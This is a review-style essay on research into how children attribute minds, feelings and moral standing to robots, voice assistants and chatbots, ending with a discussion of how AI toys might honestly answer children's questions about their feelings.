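Some children may be unsure what a robot is. Among preschoolers who had played with a robot dog, a quarter said it was alive and half attributed biological properties to it. Goldman, Baumann and Poulin-Dubois note in *Preschoolers' anthropomorphizing of robots* that researchers disagree about when children can consistently tell living things from non-living things.

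But confusion doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, because children who know more about robots don't attribute less to them in every respect. In 2008, Bernstein and Crowley found that children with little experience of robots tended to say that a robot was alive and had a mind. Those with more experience were less likely to call it alive but more likely to say it had a kind of intelligence unlike that of people or animals.

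Pretence is a stronger alternative explanation, because children pretend so much. Roughly two-thirds of children aged three to seven have an imaginary companion, either an invisible friend or a toy with a personality. Severson and Carlson therefore distinguish acting *as if* a robot had a mind from acting on the belief that it has one. An observer couldn't tell which a five-year-old is doing when she kisses her toy goodnight.

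Adults often behave as if computers had feelings. In experiments by Clifford Nass and his colleagues, people gave politer feedback on a computer tutor when they entered it on the same computer than when they filled in a paper form. The same people said it was inappropriate to attribute human traits to computers. Nass and Youngme Moon thought that people applied social habits without thinking, whereas the psychologist Herbert Clark thought they were knowingly joining in a kind of make-believe. Unlike most adults, children often say outright that a robot has feelings.

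Even when people plainly describe a machine in mental terms, they may not believe that it really has mental states. Datteri (2025), in *Folk-Ontological Stances Towards Robots and Psychological Human Likeness*, argues for studying whether people inwardly believe that a robot's mental states are real, which counting the mental words they use does not show.

Severson and Carlson give one reason to doubt that children are pretending. A child who gives a teddy bear a personality invents it and can change it whenever she likes. A robot's makers have decided how it behaves, so she has much less to invent. Children do play with ready-made characters such as Batman, but usually by pretending to be him.

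*Children's Understanding of Robots* (Barker, Severson and Lindner, 2018) compared how 90 children, 30 each aged five, seven and nine, responded to Pleo, a robot that moved by itself, and a stuffed animal puppet. Each child fed, petted and played tug-of-war with both, then played freely with each for up to five minutes and answered 17 questions about it. Children spent 39% of their free play with the puppet bringing it to life, for example by making it move. With the robot, they spent 7% of the time on this and 23% trying to get it to respond. They also rated the robot as more alive than the puppet and more able to perceive and think. Barker and colleagues conclude that children pretend with puppets but treat robots as a new kind of thing.

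The children's behaviour is weaker evidence of what they believed than it seems. A puppet lies still unless a child moves it, while Pleo moves on its own, so children had less need to animate Pleo whatever they believed about it. A child who offered Pleo a leaf and waited for it to eat could also have been pretending. The interview answers are harder to explain as pretence, because children had the same chance to be playful about both toys and still attributed more thought to the robot. However, they rated the puppet highly for social qualities such as friendship, so saying "it can be my friend" in an interview does not show that a child believes the toy has a mind.

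In *Imagining Others' Minds*, Severson and Woodard (2018) studied how pretending relates to anthropomorphism in apparently the same 90 children. They asked 12 questions, such as whether a television has feelings, whether a robot knows what it is, and whether a tree thinks for itself, and scored the answers from 0 ("no") to 3 ("yes, a lot"). The children averaged 0.59 for technology and inanimate nature together and 1.53 for animals. About 93% said they had pretended to be an animal, another person or a machine, and 72% reported a current or past imaginary companion.

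Children who had pretended to be more of these kinds of things also attributed more to technology and nature, after accounting for age. Those with invisible friends attributed more than those whose companions were toys. Severson and Woodard suggest that children use the same imaginative skill to imagine a mind for an invisible friend and to suppose that a computer has one. They still consider the two distinct, because children can sincerely believe that the computer has a mind.

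Their results fit that account but do not establish it. If some children took the questions as a game, those who most liked pretending would have played along most, producing the same correlation. Only 19 children had an invisible friend, and only one of the 12 questions was about a robot. The study does show that children of the same age differ in how readily they imagine minds, and that this difference is related to how they play.

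### Stretched words

A child may also be using an ordinary word in a stretched sense. Adults say that a phone "thinks" they are in another town without meaning that it has a mind. *What preschoolers know about animate and inanimate objects* raises a similar doubt about Piaget's interviews. A question such as "Does the sun know where it is going?" presupposes that the sun can know things. A child who finds this odd may decide that the interviewer is playing and answer playfully too.

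Flanagan, Wong and Kushnir (2023), in *The minds of machines*, found that children understood one phrase differently depending on their age. They interviewed 127 American children aged 4 to 11 about the robot vacuum cleaner Roomba, the voice assistant Alexa and the small humanoid robot Nao. In one story, someone had programmed Roomba to clean only the bedroom, and today it was cleaning the bedroom. They asked the children whether Roomba was doing this on purpose or by accident, and whether it had to do it or could choose to do something else.

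With each extra year of age, the odds that a child said "on purpose" rose by 61%, while the odds that the child said the machine could choose otherwise fell by 37%. Flanagan and colleagues suggest that older children meant "by design" rather than "deliberately", as in "a chair has four legs on purpose", which would explain why the two answers moved in opposite directions. If so, a five-year-old and a ten-year-old can give the same answer and mean different things.

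This explanation works better for some words than for others. "Know", "hear" and "remember" have fairly natural mechanical senses, and a smart speaker that answers questions does in some sense hear them. "Scared" and "sad" are harder to interpret mechanically, so a child who says that a toy gets sad is more likely to be pretending or expressing a belief.

Probably all of these happen, sometimes in the same child. The best evidence for the new-category hypothesis is that children can attribute a mind to something they don't consider alive, which neither confusion nor pretence explains well. This affects what an honest AI should say. If a child thinks a toy is a machine with feelings, "I'm a computer helper, not a person" is consistent with her belief. To contradict her, the toy would have to say something about feelings.

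### Thinking, perceiving and feeling

Flanagan and colleagues showed each child a video, about 20 seconds long, of each machine at work. Roomba moved around a bedroom, Alexa answered a man's questions, and Nao recited lines from a film with gestures. The children then used the same scale from 0 to 3 to answer questions such as whether the machine could think, feel pain or get upset.

The researchers grouped questions that children tended to answer alike. One group, called Experience, covered hunger, pain, fear, being upset and being ticklish. Another, called Mind, covered thinking, knowing good from bad, and choosing to move or talk. Having feelings belonged partly to both. A separate group covered how people should treat the machines. Children also rated each machine from 0 (very like a computer) to 5 (very like a person).

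| Machine | What children saw it do | Experience (0–3) | Mind (0–3) | Likeness to a person (0–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roomba | Move | 0.35 | 0.66 | 0.95 |
| Alexa | Talk | Close to Roomba | 1.06 | 1.07 |
| Nao | Move and talk | 0.83 | 1.19 | 2.08 |

Alexa has almost no body, yet children rated its mind about as highly as Nao's. They rated it much lower on hunger and pain. Children's answers about whether a device could get upset correlated with their answers about pain and hunger for Roomba, but with their answers about thinking for Alexa. Children seem to accept that a voice could be upset without having a body that could hurt.

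Attributions of both kinds fell with age. Mind scores dropped by about 0.16 points a year for all three machines, while experience scores dropped faster, by between 0.18 and 0.25 points a year, with the steepest drop for Nao. From age 4 to 11, the drop for Nao comes to well over half the scale. Severson and Carlson had said that a real new category should outlast childhood, so a decline this steep counts against the hypothesis, at least for feelings.

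Children's ratings of how much the robot Nao resembled a person did not change reliably with age. Four-year-olds and eleven-year-olds agreed that Nao was a little more like a computer than a person, but disagreed about whether it could be frightened. So learning what a robot is does not by itself determine which feelings a child thinks it can have.

Young children may also say yes too easily, and Flanagan and colleagues acknowledge that their yes-or-no questions cannot separate this habit from real belief. Some of the decline could therefore reflect children becoming more careful about answering. When 16 children seemed puzzled by the word "programmed", the interviewers explained that it means someone made the machine do something. About 81% of these children said that the machine could still choose to do otherwise, against 49% of the rest. They may have understood less to begin with, but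 they evidently did not learn from the explanation that a program limits a machine.

Answers to Severson and Woodard's questions also suggest that children stop believing machines have feelings before they stop believing machines think. The average answer on whether a television has feelings fell from 0.67 at age five to 0.27 at nine. The average on whether a computer thinks for itself was 0.97 at five, 0.43 at seven and 1.07 at nine. This is only a hint, because the differences between age groups on technology and nature as a whole were too small to be reliable.

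In their Italian picture study of NAO and the more mechanical Robovie, Manzi and colleagues also scored each kind of mental state separately. Overall, children credited the robots most with wants and intentions and least with imagination, which included pretending and joking. Five-year-olds thought NAO could perceive and know more than Robovie but otherwise rated the two much alike. Seven- and nine-year-olds also gave NAO more emotions and wants, so a human shape mattered more to the older children.

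Manzi and colleagues found the opposite age pattern for emotions from Flanagan and colleagues. Their Italian five-year-olds gave NAO fewer emotions than seven- and nine-year-olds did, because they readily gave it happy feelings but were unwilling to say that it could be angry, sad or afraid. Manzi and colleagues think the five-year-olds saw NAO as a good playmate that has no bad moods. In Flanagan and colleagues' study, American four- and five-year-olds were the most willing of all to say that a robot could be scared or upset. The Americans had seen NAO move and talk while the Italians had seen a photograph, and the questions differed too, so it is hard to say which result is more typical. Designers should not assume that all young children expect a toy to have the full range of human feelings.

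What children attribute to a robot also depends on whether it seems to act by itself. In *Children's Psychological and Moral Attributions to a Humanoid Robot* (Lopez-Mobilia, 2015), five- and seven-year-olds met a Nao robot called Robbie. For some children, an adult appeared to control it with a device attached by a cable. For the others, the same robot appeared to move on its own. Children attributed more psychological properties to the robot when it seemed to act by itself, and five-year-olds attributed more than seven-year-olds did.

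Children who meet a robot can also attribute more thought and feeling to it than interviews about pictures would suggest for their age. In *Robovie, You'll Have to Go into the Closet Now* (Kahn, Kanda and colleagues, 2012), 90 children aged 9, 12 and 15 spent 15 minutes with the robot Robovie. Most of them thought afterwards that it was intelligent and had feelings, which also bears on whether they thought anyone could wrong it.

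### When humanlike robots become creepy

Older children can see more of a mind in a humanlike robot and still dislike it. This reaction is called the uncanny valley. The idea is that people warm to robots as they become more humanlike, until the likeness becomes unsettling. Brink, Gray and Wellman's *Creepiness Creeps In* found that this aversion begins only at around age nine. Each participant saw either a machine-like robot or a very humanlike one and said how it made them feel (for example, "weird or happy") and what it could do (for example, whether it thought for itself). Children over nine, like adults, found the humanlike robot creepier.

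Other research has found uncanny-valley responses to humanoid faces even in infants, according to *Young children's anthropomorphism of an AI chatbot* (Kim, Chin and colleagues, 2025). Infants cannot say that a robot is creepy, so researchers have to infer the response from their behaviour, and it may not be the same reaction that a ten-year-old reports.

The two lines of research lead to nearly opposite advice for designers. Brink and Wellman (2017) suggest that robots for young children might look more human or seem to have minds of their own, and that robots for older children perhaps should not look so human. Manzi and colleagues conclude that robots for young children can look quite mechanical, because young children attribute minds to them anyway, while older children do so only if the robot looks more human. Brink and Wellman want children to feel comfortable, and Manzi and colleagues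 want them to perceive the robot as humanlike. Neither goal is to give children an accurate idea of the machine, so a designer who cared most about that might reject both pieces of advice for the youngest users.

### Robots in theory-of-mind stories

Goldman, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *Children's attribution of mental states to humans and social robots*, gave four-year-olds the Theory of Mind Scale, the sequence of short stories that includes Mr Jones and his snack. The main character was either a human or a NAO robot. The children also answered interview questions, and in general they did about as well on the stories as on the interview.

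A second experiment with five-year-olds used toy figures of several humanoid robots. The children attributed beliefs and desires to the robots in the stories much as they did to the humans. But they did not anthropomorphize the robots when the researchers asked them directly which biological, psychological, sensory and mechanical properties belong to people, robots, animals and artefacts.

Goldman and colleagues take this to mean that preschoolers extend their reasoning about minds to robots, especially in stories that suit them. A more modest reading is that the children were following a story. Mr Jones is a toy man, and a child can predict which snack he will choose without thinking that the toy really wants a carrot. She can do the same for a toy robot, so her answer may not show what she thinks real robots are like. The direct questions are better evidence of that, and in answering them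 the five-year-olds distinguished robots from people.

The contrast is a good example of a child reasoning as if a robot had a mind without committing to the belief that it does. It also suggests conversation may matter a great deal for AI toys. A toy that says it lives in the mountains and missed its friend today is telling a story, and the child may answer as part of that story. She might still say no if someone seriously asked her at bedtime whether the toy had been lonely.

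### A chatbot that tells stories

Kim and colleagues tested a product much closer to today's AI toys. They built a storytelling partner called Fluffo, an animated on-screen red panda that spoke with the help of the language model GPT-4. A researcher checked each reply before the panda spoke it. Twenty-three children aged five and six each drew a picture and told stories about it with Fluffo, with a parent, and finally with both, for up to ten minutes each time. Only two of the children had used an AI chatbot before.

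Afterwards the children answered questions about both the chatbot and the parent, using the questionnaire from Manzi and colleagues' study. The researchers dropped the questions about wants and intentions because more than half of the children had missing answers. The table gives the average scores, out of 5, for the remaining questions.

| Ability | Chatbot | Parent |
|---|---|---|
| Perceiving, such as seeing and hearing | 4.00 | 4.95 |
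| Having emotions | 3.57 | 4.86 |
| Imagining, such as pretending and joking | 3.71 | 4.57 |
| Knowing, such as understanding and learning | 4.44 | 4.85 |

Children rated the parent higher on everything, but the chatbot's scores are high for a machine. By comparison, the Italian five-year-olds gave the robots in the pictures roughly 3 out of 5 overall. Manzi and colleagues had concluded that children regard imagination as something only humans have, but children who had just made up stories with Fluffo gave it 3.71 for imagination. They may have been reporting what they had seen it do. The high score for knowing could also be partly right, since the system did take in what they said and use it. The emotions score, the one that would worry a critic of companion toys, was the lowest of the four but still well above the middle of the scale.

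Eighteen of the children gave usable brain recordings during the storytelling. They wore a cap that shines near-infrared light through the skull to track oxygen in the blood, which rises where the brain is working harder. The main result concerned a region towards the upper middle of the frontal lobes, which is active when people think about what somebody else knows or intends. Children who rated the chatbot's ability to perceive more highly had more activity on the right side of this region when they were alone with the chatbot (a correlation of 0.68). When a parent joined in, higher ratings went with less activity there (a correlation of −0.66). There was no such link when children were with only the parent.

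Kim and colleagues suggest that a child who thinks the chatbot can see and hear her works harder to guess what it has in mind, and that a parent takes over some of this work. That is possible, but the evidence is thin. The session with both partners always came last, when the child already knew Fluffo. The researchers also measured activity in each session against the average over all three, so a high reading in one session tends to go with a low one in another, and the two correlations are partly the same result. Extra activity in this region also does not show that a child believes the chatbot has a mind, since people think about the minds of characters in novels too.

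Children with more activity in this region when alone with the chatbot also tended to report feeling more scared at the end. Average fear was only 1.27 on a scale from 1 to 4, so hardly any of them were scared, and one or two children could account for the pattern. Average happiness was 3.64. The researchers asked about mood only once, after all three sessions, and did not correct this analysis for multiple comparisons.

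How human the chatbot, Fluffo, seemed to a child did not predict whether the child preferred it or how many conversational turns the child took with it. The study is too small to rule out a link, but it does not support the common assumption that children talk more to an AI because they think it has a mind. Eight of 19 children liked the session with Fluffo alone best, seven preferred the session with both Fluffo and their parent, and four preferred the one with only their parent. When asked whom they wanted for the next story, half of the 20 children who answered chose both.

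### From bodies to voices and text

Research on robots suggests that a chatbot does not need a body for a child to think it has a mind. After a short video in which Alexa only answered questions, children judged its mind to be close to Nao's. A young child may therefore find a voice that says "I'm sad" quite believable. "I'm hungry" should be less believable, because children seem to connect hunger with bodies. The findings on creepy faces probably do not apply to a plain speaker or a page of text, and researchers would need separate experiments to learn whether a very humanlike voice unsettles children in the same way.

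A partner's body still affects how children respond to it. Preschoolers work out what a person likes from where the person looks, but they do not do this with a robot (Manzi, 2026, *Preschoolers attribute preferences in response to human but not robot gaze*). One of the researchers argues in Neuroscience News' *Children Read Intent in Human Eyes but Not in Robots* that communication, especially for children, depends on presence and shared context as well as words. If that is right, a chatbot that can only talk should seem less of a partner than a person in the room. Fluffo had both an animated face and a voice, so its high ratings do not show how much each contributed.

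There is even less evidence about text chatbots. The youngest children, who attribute the most to machines, cannot read well enough to use one. Those who can read are mostly at an age when children say in interviews that machines feel little. But those interviews were about vacuum cleaners, simple voice assistants and robots with a few prepared lines, and the children may have learned their scepticism from the machines' failures. One six-year-old told Flanagan and colleagues why Alexa could not get upset: "I tried it before but she's like 'I'm not sure about that.'" A chatbot built on a modern language model would have answered her, and if it had said she had hurt its feelings, she might well have concluded that it could get upset.

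## When children think a robot can be wronged

A child who thinks a machine can get upset may also think it is wrong to upset it. Moral regard means treating something as an entity that people can wrong, not only as property they can waste or damage. A child with this regard for a toy takes on duties towards it. If she believes the toy is afraid of the dark, she has a reason to leave a light on for it and may feel guilty when she forgets.

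### The robot in the closet

In their 2012 study with the robot Robovie, Kahn and colleagues tested whether children would object when someone treated a robot badly. They recruited 90 children, 30 each aged 9, 12 and 15. An operator secretly controlled Robovie remotely, which let it do more than it could on its own and behave almost identically with every child.

Robovie greeted each child by name, shook hands and showed them an aquarium. It complimented them on their orange shoes, although the shoes were not orange, and then apologised for seeing colours badly. More than half of the children did not correct the mistake, and over a third of those later said they had wanted to be polite or found the moment awkward. After a round of I Spy, Robovie asked for a hug, and 94% of the children gave it one.

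During the next round, a second experimenter came in and told Robovie to go into the closet because nobody needed it any more. Robovie objected that this was unfair because it hadn't had enough chances to guess. The experimenter replied that Robovie was just a robot and that this didn't matter to it. Robovie answered that it did matter and that the remark had hurt its feelings. As the experimenter led it away by the arm, Robovie said, "I'm scared of being in the closet. It's dark in there." Very few of the children said anything while this happened.

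An interviewer then questioned each child for 50 minutes. A child who says "that's not all right" may mean only that it was rude or against the rules, so Kahn and colleagues used a stricter, three-part test. The child had to say that putting Robovie in the closet was not all right, and that it would still be wrong in a country where people did it all the time, which separates a moral judgment from a local custom. The child also had to give a reason about Robovie's welfare or fairness to Robovie. The interviewer asked the same questions about putting a person or a broom in the closet.

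Overall, 54% of the children said it was not all right to put Robovie in the closet, compared with 98% for a person and none for the broom. Only 31% passed the whole three-part test for Robovie. But only 74% passed it for a person, so the test evidently misses some children who think the victim was wronged.

The table gives the percentage of children who agreed with some of the judgments. For the last judgment listed, the interviewer asked them to imagine that aliens had landed on an Earth with robots but no people, so that no human owner would lose anything.

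| Judgment | Age 9 | Age 12 | Age 15 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It was not all right to put Robovie in the closet | 57 | 70 | 37 | 54 |
| It was not all right to stop Robovie's turn in the game | 70 | 93 | 57 | 73 |
| A person cannot own Robovie | 13 | 20 | 10 | 14 |
| A person cannot sell Robovie | 17 | 12 | 3 | 11 |
| Robovie should get paid if it teaches all day | 50 | 50 | 24 | 42 |
| Robovie should be allowed to vote for president | 53 | 27 | 20 | 33 |
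| Aliens should not crush Robovie to recycle its parts | 87 | 93 | 57 | 79 |

Most children thought people could be unfair to Robovie, but very few thought it had a right not to be owned or sold. More than half of the nine-year-olds would have let Robovie vote, even though only 13% objected to someone owning it. The children were probably judging each question separately, without a settled idea of what people owe a robot.

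### What age does and does not predict

The 15-year-olds showed less moral regard than the younger children, but the 9- and 12-year-olds did not differ significantly. On the closet question, the gap between 57% and 70% amounts to four children. Kahn and colleagues also combined 14 moral questions into one scale, which averaged 8.3 at age nine, 8.9 at twelve and 5.6 at fifteen. A designer who wanted to adjust a robot to children's moral regard year by year could not assume that it declines steadily with age.

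Children of the same age also varied widely. Kahn and colleagues grouped the children by their answers about Robovie's mind, social qualities and moral claims. Of the 30 fifteen-year-olds, 14 were in the group that credited Robovie with little of any of these, but six were in the group that credited it with the most, along with 11 of the nine-year-olds. Another eight children, of various ages, thought people owed Robovie a lot morally but doubted that it had much of a mind.

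The study included no adults, so it cannot show whether the decline continues. Kahn and colleagues point out that adolescents might be the most sceptical age group.

### What the plea may have added

Every child heard Robovie plead, so the study cannot show how much the plea mattered. A child who said that putting Robovie in the closet was wrong "because he was scared" may have been repeating what the robot had just told her. The interviewer also quoted Robovie's complaint about the game and asked whether the child agreed with it, and 88% did. To measure the effect of the plea, researchers would have needed to have Robovie go into the closet silently in front of half of the children.

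The results are also harder to interpret because a person controlled Robovie remotely. When the interviewer mentioned another child who thought that a person at a computer was controlling Robovie, 81% of the children disagreed. Their mistake was reasonable, since the operator enabled Robovie to follow the conversation as well as a person would. Their answers show how children respond to a machine that seems socially competent, which made the study more relevant to later AI than to most robots of 2012.

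Kahn and colleagues doubt that the children were only pretending, partly because the children kept to their views through a long interview in which they had to explain themselves. The researchers also cite a study by Rachel Severson, a member of the team, who asked children aged 7 and 10 whether they had to pretend that the robot dinosaur Pleo could feel. Children who said a stuffed dog could feel admitted they were pretending, but children who said Pleo could feel did not.

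### Why "not OK to throw it away" is a poor measure

Earlier studies used AIBO, a Sony robot dog that sold for about $1,500. In 2009, Gail Melson and her colleagues compared it with a live dog and concluded that 76% of children granted AIBO moral standing, compared with 86% for the live dog. But two of their five moral questions asked whether it would be OK to throw AIBO in the garbage, or to destroy it, if the child no longer liked it. Kahn and colleagues note that a child could also say it was "not OK" to destroy an expensive computer, because that would be wasteful.

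When researchers instead read more than 3,000 posts in online forums for AIBO owners, they found that only 12% of the owners attributed moral standing to the robot, although 60% described it as having mental states. The 12% figure is probably too low, because nobody had asked the owners about morality. Someone who writes about how her robot plays with a ball may also think it would be wrong to hurt it.

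Children's behavior leaves a similar doubt. *Children's Conceptions of the Moral Standing of a Humanoid Robot* (Shen, 2015) describes a 2006 study in which 80 preschoolers played with the robot dog AIBO and with a stuffed dog. They threw or otherwise mistreated the stuffed dog 184 times and AIBO 39 times. They may have treated AIBO better because they cared about its feelings, or because they were being careful with an unfamiliar machine that moved by itself.

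### A robot that does not plead

Shen, who had also worked on the Robovie study, tested Momo, a cheaper and much less capable robot. It was about 12 inches tall, had an iPhone for a face and was on sale to families. Nobody controlled it remotely, and it often misunderstood questions. Sixty children aged 8 to 9 and sixty aged 14 to 15 took part. Half of each age group met the robot, and the other half met the same character on the iPhone alone.

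After about eight minutes of simple conversation, jokes and music, a member of Shen's team came in and asked Momo, "How are you?" Momo answered as if the question were about its age. After five failed attempts, the visitor said this was frustrating, hit Momo on the head with a book and left. Momo looked dazed, then blank, and reported that it had lost some data. It did not say it was hurt or frightened, or ask anyone to stop.

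Shen used the three-part test from the Robovie study. She also asked about hitting a person, a pet and a phone that only made calls and sent texts. The table shows how many children said "not all right" and how many passed the whole test. The last three rows come from the children who had met the robot.

| What someone hits | "Not all right", ages 8–9 | "Not all right", ages 14–15 | Passed the test, ages 8–9 | Passed the test, ages 14–15 |
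|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momo the robot | 100% | 90% | 93% | 43% |
| Momo on a phone screen | 100% | 57% | 47% | 17% |
| A basic phone | 70% | 47% | 3% | 0% |
| A pet | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| A person | 100% | 100% | 100% | 97% |

The answers about the basic phone confirm the problem with the AIBO questions. Most of the younger children said it was not all right to hit the phone, but only one passed the test by giving a reason that concerned the phone itself. Researchers who had recorded only "not all right" would have concluded that 70% of these children thought a phone could be wronged.

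Children's answers about pets help explain the low figures for Robovie's rights. Hardly any of the children in Shen's study objected to people owning and selling pets, although nearly all of them thought hitting one was wrong in itself. A child who says people may buy and sell Robovie could therefore still care how they treat it.

Momo's reaction suggests that a robot does not have to plead for young children to think someone has wronged it. But comparing the 93% with the results for Robovie does not show that pleading makes no difference. A blow to the head is more obviously harmful than time in a closet, and a report of lost data is a sign of damage. Shen also counted some reasons that the earlier research had not, such as "it has feelings" with no mention of hurting them. When judging the robot, 77% of the younger children and 30% of the older ones met the earlier standard.

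Removing the body halved the number of younger children who thought hitting Momo wronged it, even though the face, voice and words stayed the same. Shen suggests that a blow seems to reach a robot more directly than it does a character on a screen. If so, the difference might be smaller for insults, or when a child stops talking to the character. The result is a reason to be cautious about applying research on robots to chatbots, but it does not show that children have little moral regard for chatbots in general.

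Some children understood that engineers had made Momo's feelings but thought they counted anyway. Shen calls this artificial emotion. Just over a third of the younger children who passed the test for the robot gave this kind of reason, as did more than half of the older ones. A 14-year-old said of Momo, "it looked like he cared a little bit, like it's programmed to." Telling such a child that a toy is only following its program would not change her mind, because she already takes that into account.

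The children's experience with phones, robots and computers did not predict whether they thought hitting Momo wronged it. But the sample was small, mostly white and well off, and Shen measured experience mainly by which devices the children owned and how often they used them.

Children may also fail to act on their moral judgments. Shen describes a study in which researchers interviewed 23 children aged five to nine who had hit, kicked or otherwise abused a Robovie robot working in a Japanese shopping mall. About three-quarters of them thought the robot was humanlike, and about half had abused it despite believing that it found this stressful or painful.

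### Stories, punishments and prizes

Younger children find it easier to answer questions about a short story than to sit through a long interview. Reinecke, Wilks and Bloom tested 415 children in three experiments and 156 adults in a fourth (*Developmental changes in the perceived moral standing of robots*). In all but one of these experiments, participants heard or read about a boy called Matt who pushes Drew to the ground and calls him a mean name. Drew was a boy, a robot or a toy bear. Participants also judged what Drew could think and feel.

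In the first experiment, 116 children aged 4 to 13 each heard about one version of Drew. The adults answered the same questions. The table gives the average ratings on a scale from 0 ("no") to 3 ("a lot").

| Question | Boy | Robot | Toy bear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did it hurt Drew? Children | 2.78 | 2.40 | 2.04 |
| Did it hurt Drew? Adults | 2.27 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| Can Drew feel hunger, fear, anger and happiness? Children | 2.50 | 1.75 | 1.25 |
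| Can Drew feel hunger, fear, anger and happiness? Adults | 2.63 | 0.34 | 0.29 |

Children thought Matt hurt the robot nearly as much as he hurt the boy, and that he deserved about the same punishment for both. Adults thought he hurt the robot no more than the toy bear. But children also gave high ratings for how much he hurt the bear, so some may only have been following the story, as they may do with Mr Jones and his snack.

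Reinecke and colleagues then asked 148 children aged five to ten about all three characters. This time they asked whether it was okay for Matt to push Drew, because someone can think a thing suffers without caring that it does. Older children found pushing the robot or the bear more acceptable, relative to pushing the boy, than younger children did. Across the three characters, children who thought Drew could feel hunger and fear were more likely to object to Matt's behaviour. Their beliefs about Drew's self-control and sense of right and wrong mattered less.

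Finally, the researchers tested whether children would give something up for a robot. They gave four tokens to each of 151 children aged five to ten, who could exchange them for a prize or give them away. Each child made this choice separately for a boy, a robot, a toy bear and a rock. The only reliable differences in average gifts were that children gave more to the boy and to the robot than to the rock. Relative to what they gave the boy, older children gave less to the robot, the bear and the rock than younger children did.

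The experiment was meant to distinguish real concern from talk, but some children gave tokens to the rock. The children chose in front of an experimenter, which Reinecke and colleagues acknowledge may have made them more generous. They also did not reliably give the robot a larger share than the bear, so the tokens are weak evidence of any special regard for robots.

In 2019, Kristyn Sommer and her colleagues studied how children aged 4 to 10 judged the moral worth of living things, robots and objects. *Developmental changes in perceived moral standing of robots* (2021), an earlier version of Reinecke and colleagues' paper, cites this study as evidence that robots get an intermediate moral standing, and that concern for at least some robots falls with age. The children's judgments also depended on the kind of mistreatment. They thought hurting a dog was as wrong as hurting a child, but that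 giving away a child was worse than giving away a dog.

The studies suggest that moral regard for robots is common among primary-school children, weaker among teenagers, and mostly absent among adults reading a short story. They disagree about the age at which it declines. Reinecke and colleagues found changes between the ages of five and ten, while Kahn and colleagues found none between nine and twelve. The studies used different robots and questions, and none followed the same children as they grew up. Nearly all of this research was about machines with bodies, mostly humanoid, and Reinecke and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to chatbots.

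### Whether an AI should evoke moral regard

Kahn and colleagues describe two ways to design a social robot and find problems with both. The first kind of robot lets people treat it as an object and does whatever a child demands. The researchers worry that a child who orders such a robot about every day may start to treat people the same way, and may miss the disagreements with other children through which moral understanding develops. The second kind objects to bad treatment, as Robovie did, and so claims a moral standing that the researchers believe robots do not have.

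Their evidence that bad habits carry over to people comes from research on violent television and video games, which are quite different from a robot that fetches a glass of water. As a middle course, a robot can insist on taking turns without saying that it is hurt. Saying "Let's finish this round first" teaches a child to wait, and it is honest whether or not the robot has feelings.

In *The Emotional Alignment Design Policy* (2025), the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Jeff Sebo argue more generally that designers should make an AI evoke emotional reactions that fit its actual capacities and moral status. A design can fail by evoking too much concern, too little, or the wrong kind of emotion. Robovie's plea evoked too much concern if the robot had no feelings, while a future machine that could suffer but looked and spoke like a kitchen appliance would evoke too little.

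The reason for the rule is that misjudging whether a machine can be wronged can lead to harm. A child may needlessly give up sleep, time with friends or a prize because they feel obliged to a machine that cannot be wronged, or may unknowingly harm one that can because they feel nothing for it. Designers influence both outcomes through the cues they choose, and a young child has little chance of checking whether those cues are accurate.

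For children, the rule supports part of the uniform view and part of the stage view. How much concern a machine deserves depends on the machine, so it is the same whether the user is eight or fifteen. But the same robot led 93% of Shen's younger children and 43% of her older ones to think that hitting it was wrong in itself. If Momo deserved no moral regard, its makers would have to present it more plainly to the younger children to get the same result. A design based on age would still misjudge many children, such as the six fifteen-year-olds who credited Robovie with the most.

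One objection is that the rule would spoil play. A teddy bear with a sad face evokes sympathy it does not deserve, yet few people think its makers did anything wrong. Schwitzgebel and Sebo recognise that their rule may conflict with users' freedom to respond as they like. They could exempt reactions a child knows are make-believe, but designers would then have to know when a child is pretending, which is hard to tell from her behaviour.

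Parents may also want children to be gentle with robots, whether or not robots can suffer, because gentleness is a good habit. This is reasonable, but it does not require a robot to claim feelings. Most of the younger children in Shen's study said that it was not all right to hit a basic phone. A parent can tell a child not to hit the robot because it might break, it belongs to her brother, or hitting things is a bad way to deal with frustration.

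A more difficult objection is that people disagree about which machines have moral status. Momo chose from a small set of stored replies, so there is little reason to think it had feelings. Philosophers disagree about whether advanced language models could have feelings and what would count as evidence of them. Schwitzgebel and Sebo's rule gives less guidance for these models, because nobody knows which reaction would fit. A compromise of moderate concern is hard to apply when a child is deciding whether she may switch off a toy, because she has to either switch it off or leave it on.

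This uncertainty also affects whether an AI may flatly deny having feelings. The table compares invented answers an AI could give when a child asks, "Does it hurt when I switch you off?"

| Answer | Argument for it | Argument against it |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes, please don't." | It would protect a machine that really could suffer | It is false for a simple toy and makes the child responsible for the toy's comfort |
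| "No, I don't have any feelings." | It is clear, and well supported for a simple toy | It claims too much if the machine's status is uncertain |
| "People aren't sure whether I have feelings." | It is accurate if experts really disagree | A young child may take it to mean yes |
| "No. You can switch me off whenever you like." | It frees the child from a duty without discussing feelings in general | It could mislead her if switching the machine off did wrong it |

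A company has reason to flatly deny that its AI has an inner life if it doesn't want customers to worry about how it treats its machines, and reason to hint at one if it wants children to stay attached to its product. Its own statement is therefore weak evidence about what the AI is like.

An AI can often avoid the general question of whether it has feelings by being specific. A chatbot that does nothing between conversations can truthfully say that it was not waiting for the child to come back, even if philosophers disagree about whether it could have feelings while it is talking. This also directly addresses what the child may feel guilty about. It is less useful when the child asks outright whether the chatbot has feelings, and for an advanced system the honest answer may be of no use to a five-year-old.

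A denial may not convince children. In the Robovie study, an adult said in front of every child that Robovie was just a robot and that the closet didn't matter to it. One child repeated the adult's point, agreed with it and added, "but he has like feelings". These children had also just heard Robovie contradict the adult, so the study does not show what they would have thought if Robovie had agreed with the adult.

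## Whether theory of mind is the right thing to adjust to

The case for adjusting an AI to a child's theory of mind rests on the assumptions that children who understand minds less well anthropomorphize machines more, and that this puts them at greater risk, for example of believing whatever a toy tells them or becoming too attached to it.

Younger children do worse on false-belief tasks and, in most studies, attribute more of a mind to machines, so it is plausible that theory of mind explains the difference. But between the ages of four and eleven, children also learn to read, find out how machines work and become more careful about answering adults' questions. Any of these changes could be why older children see less of a mind in a robot.

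### Two opposite predictions

Even in theory, it is unclear whether people who understand minds better should attribute them to things more or less often. People who find minds hard to understand might attribute them too freely. Severson and Woodard discuss a study by White and Remington in which 56% of autistic adults said they personified objects. White and Remington suggested that difficulty in understanding minds might be the cause.

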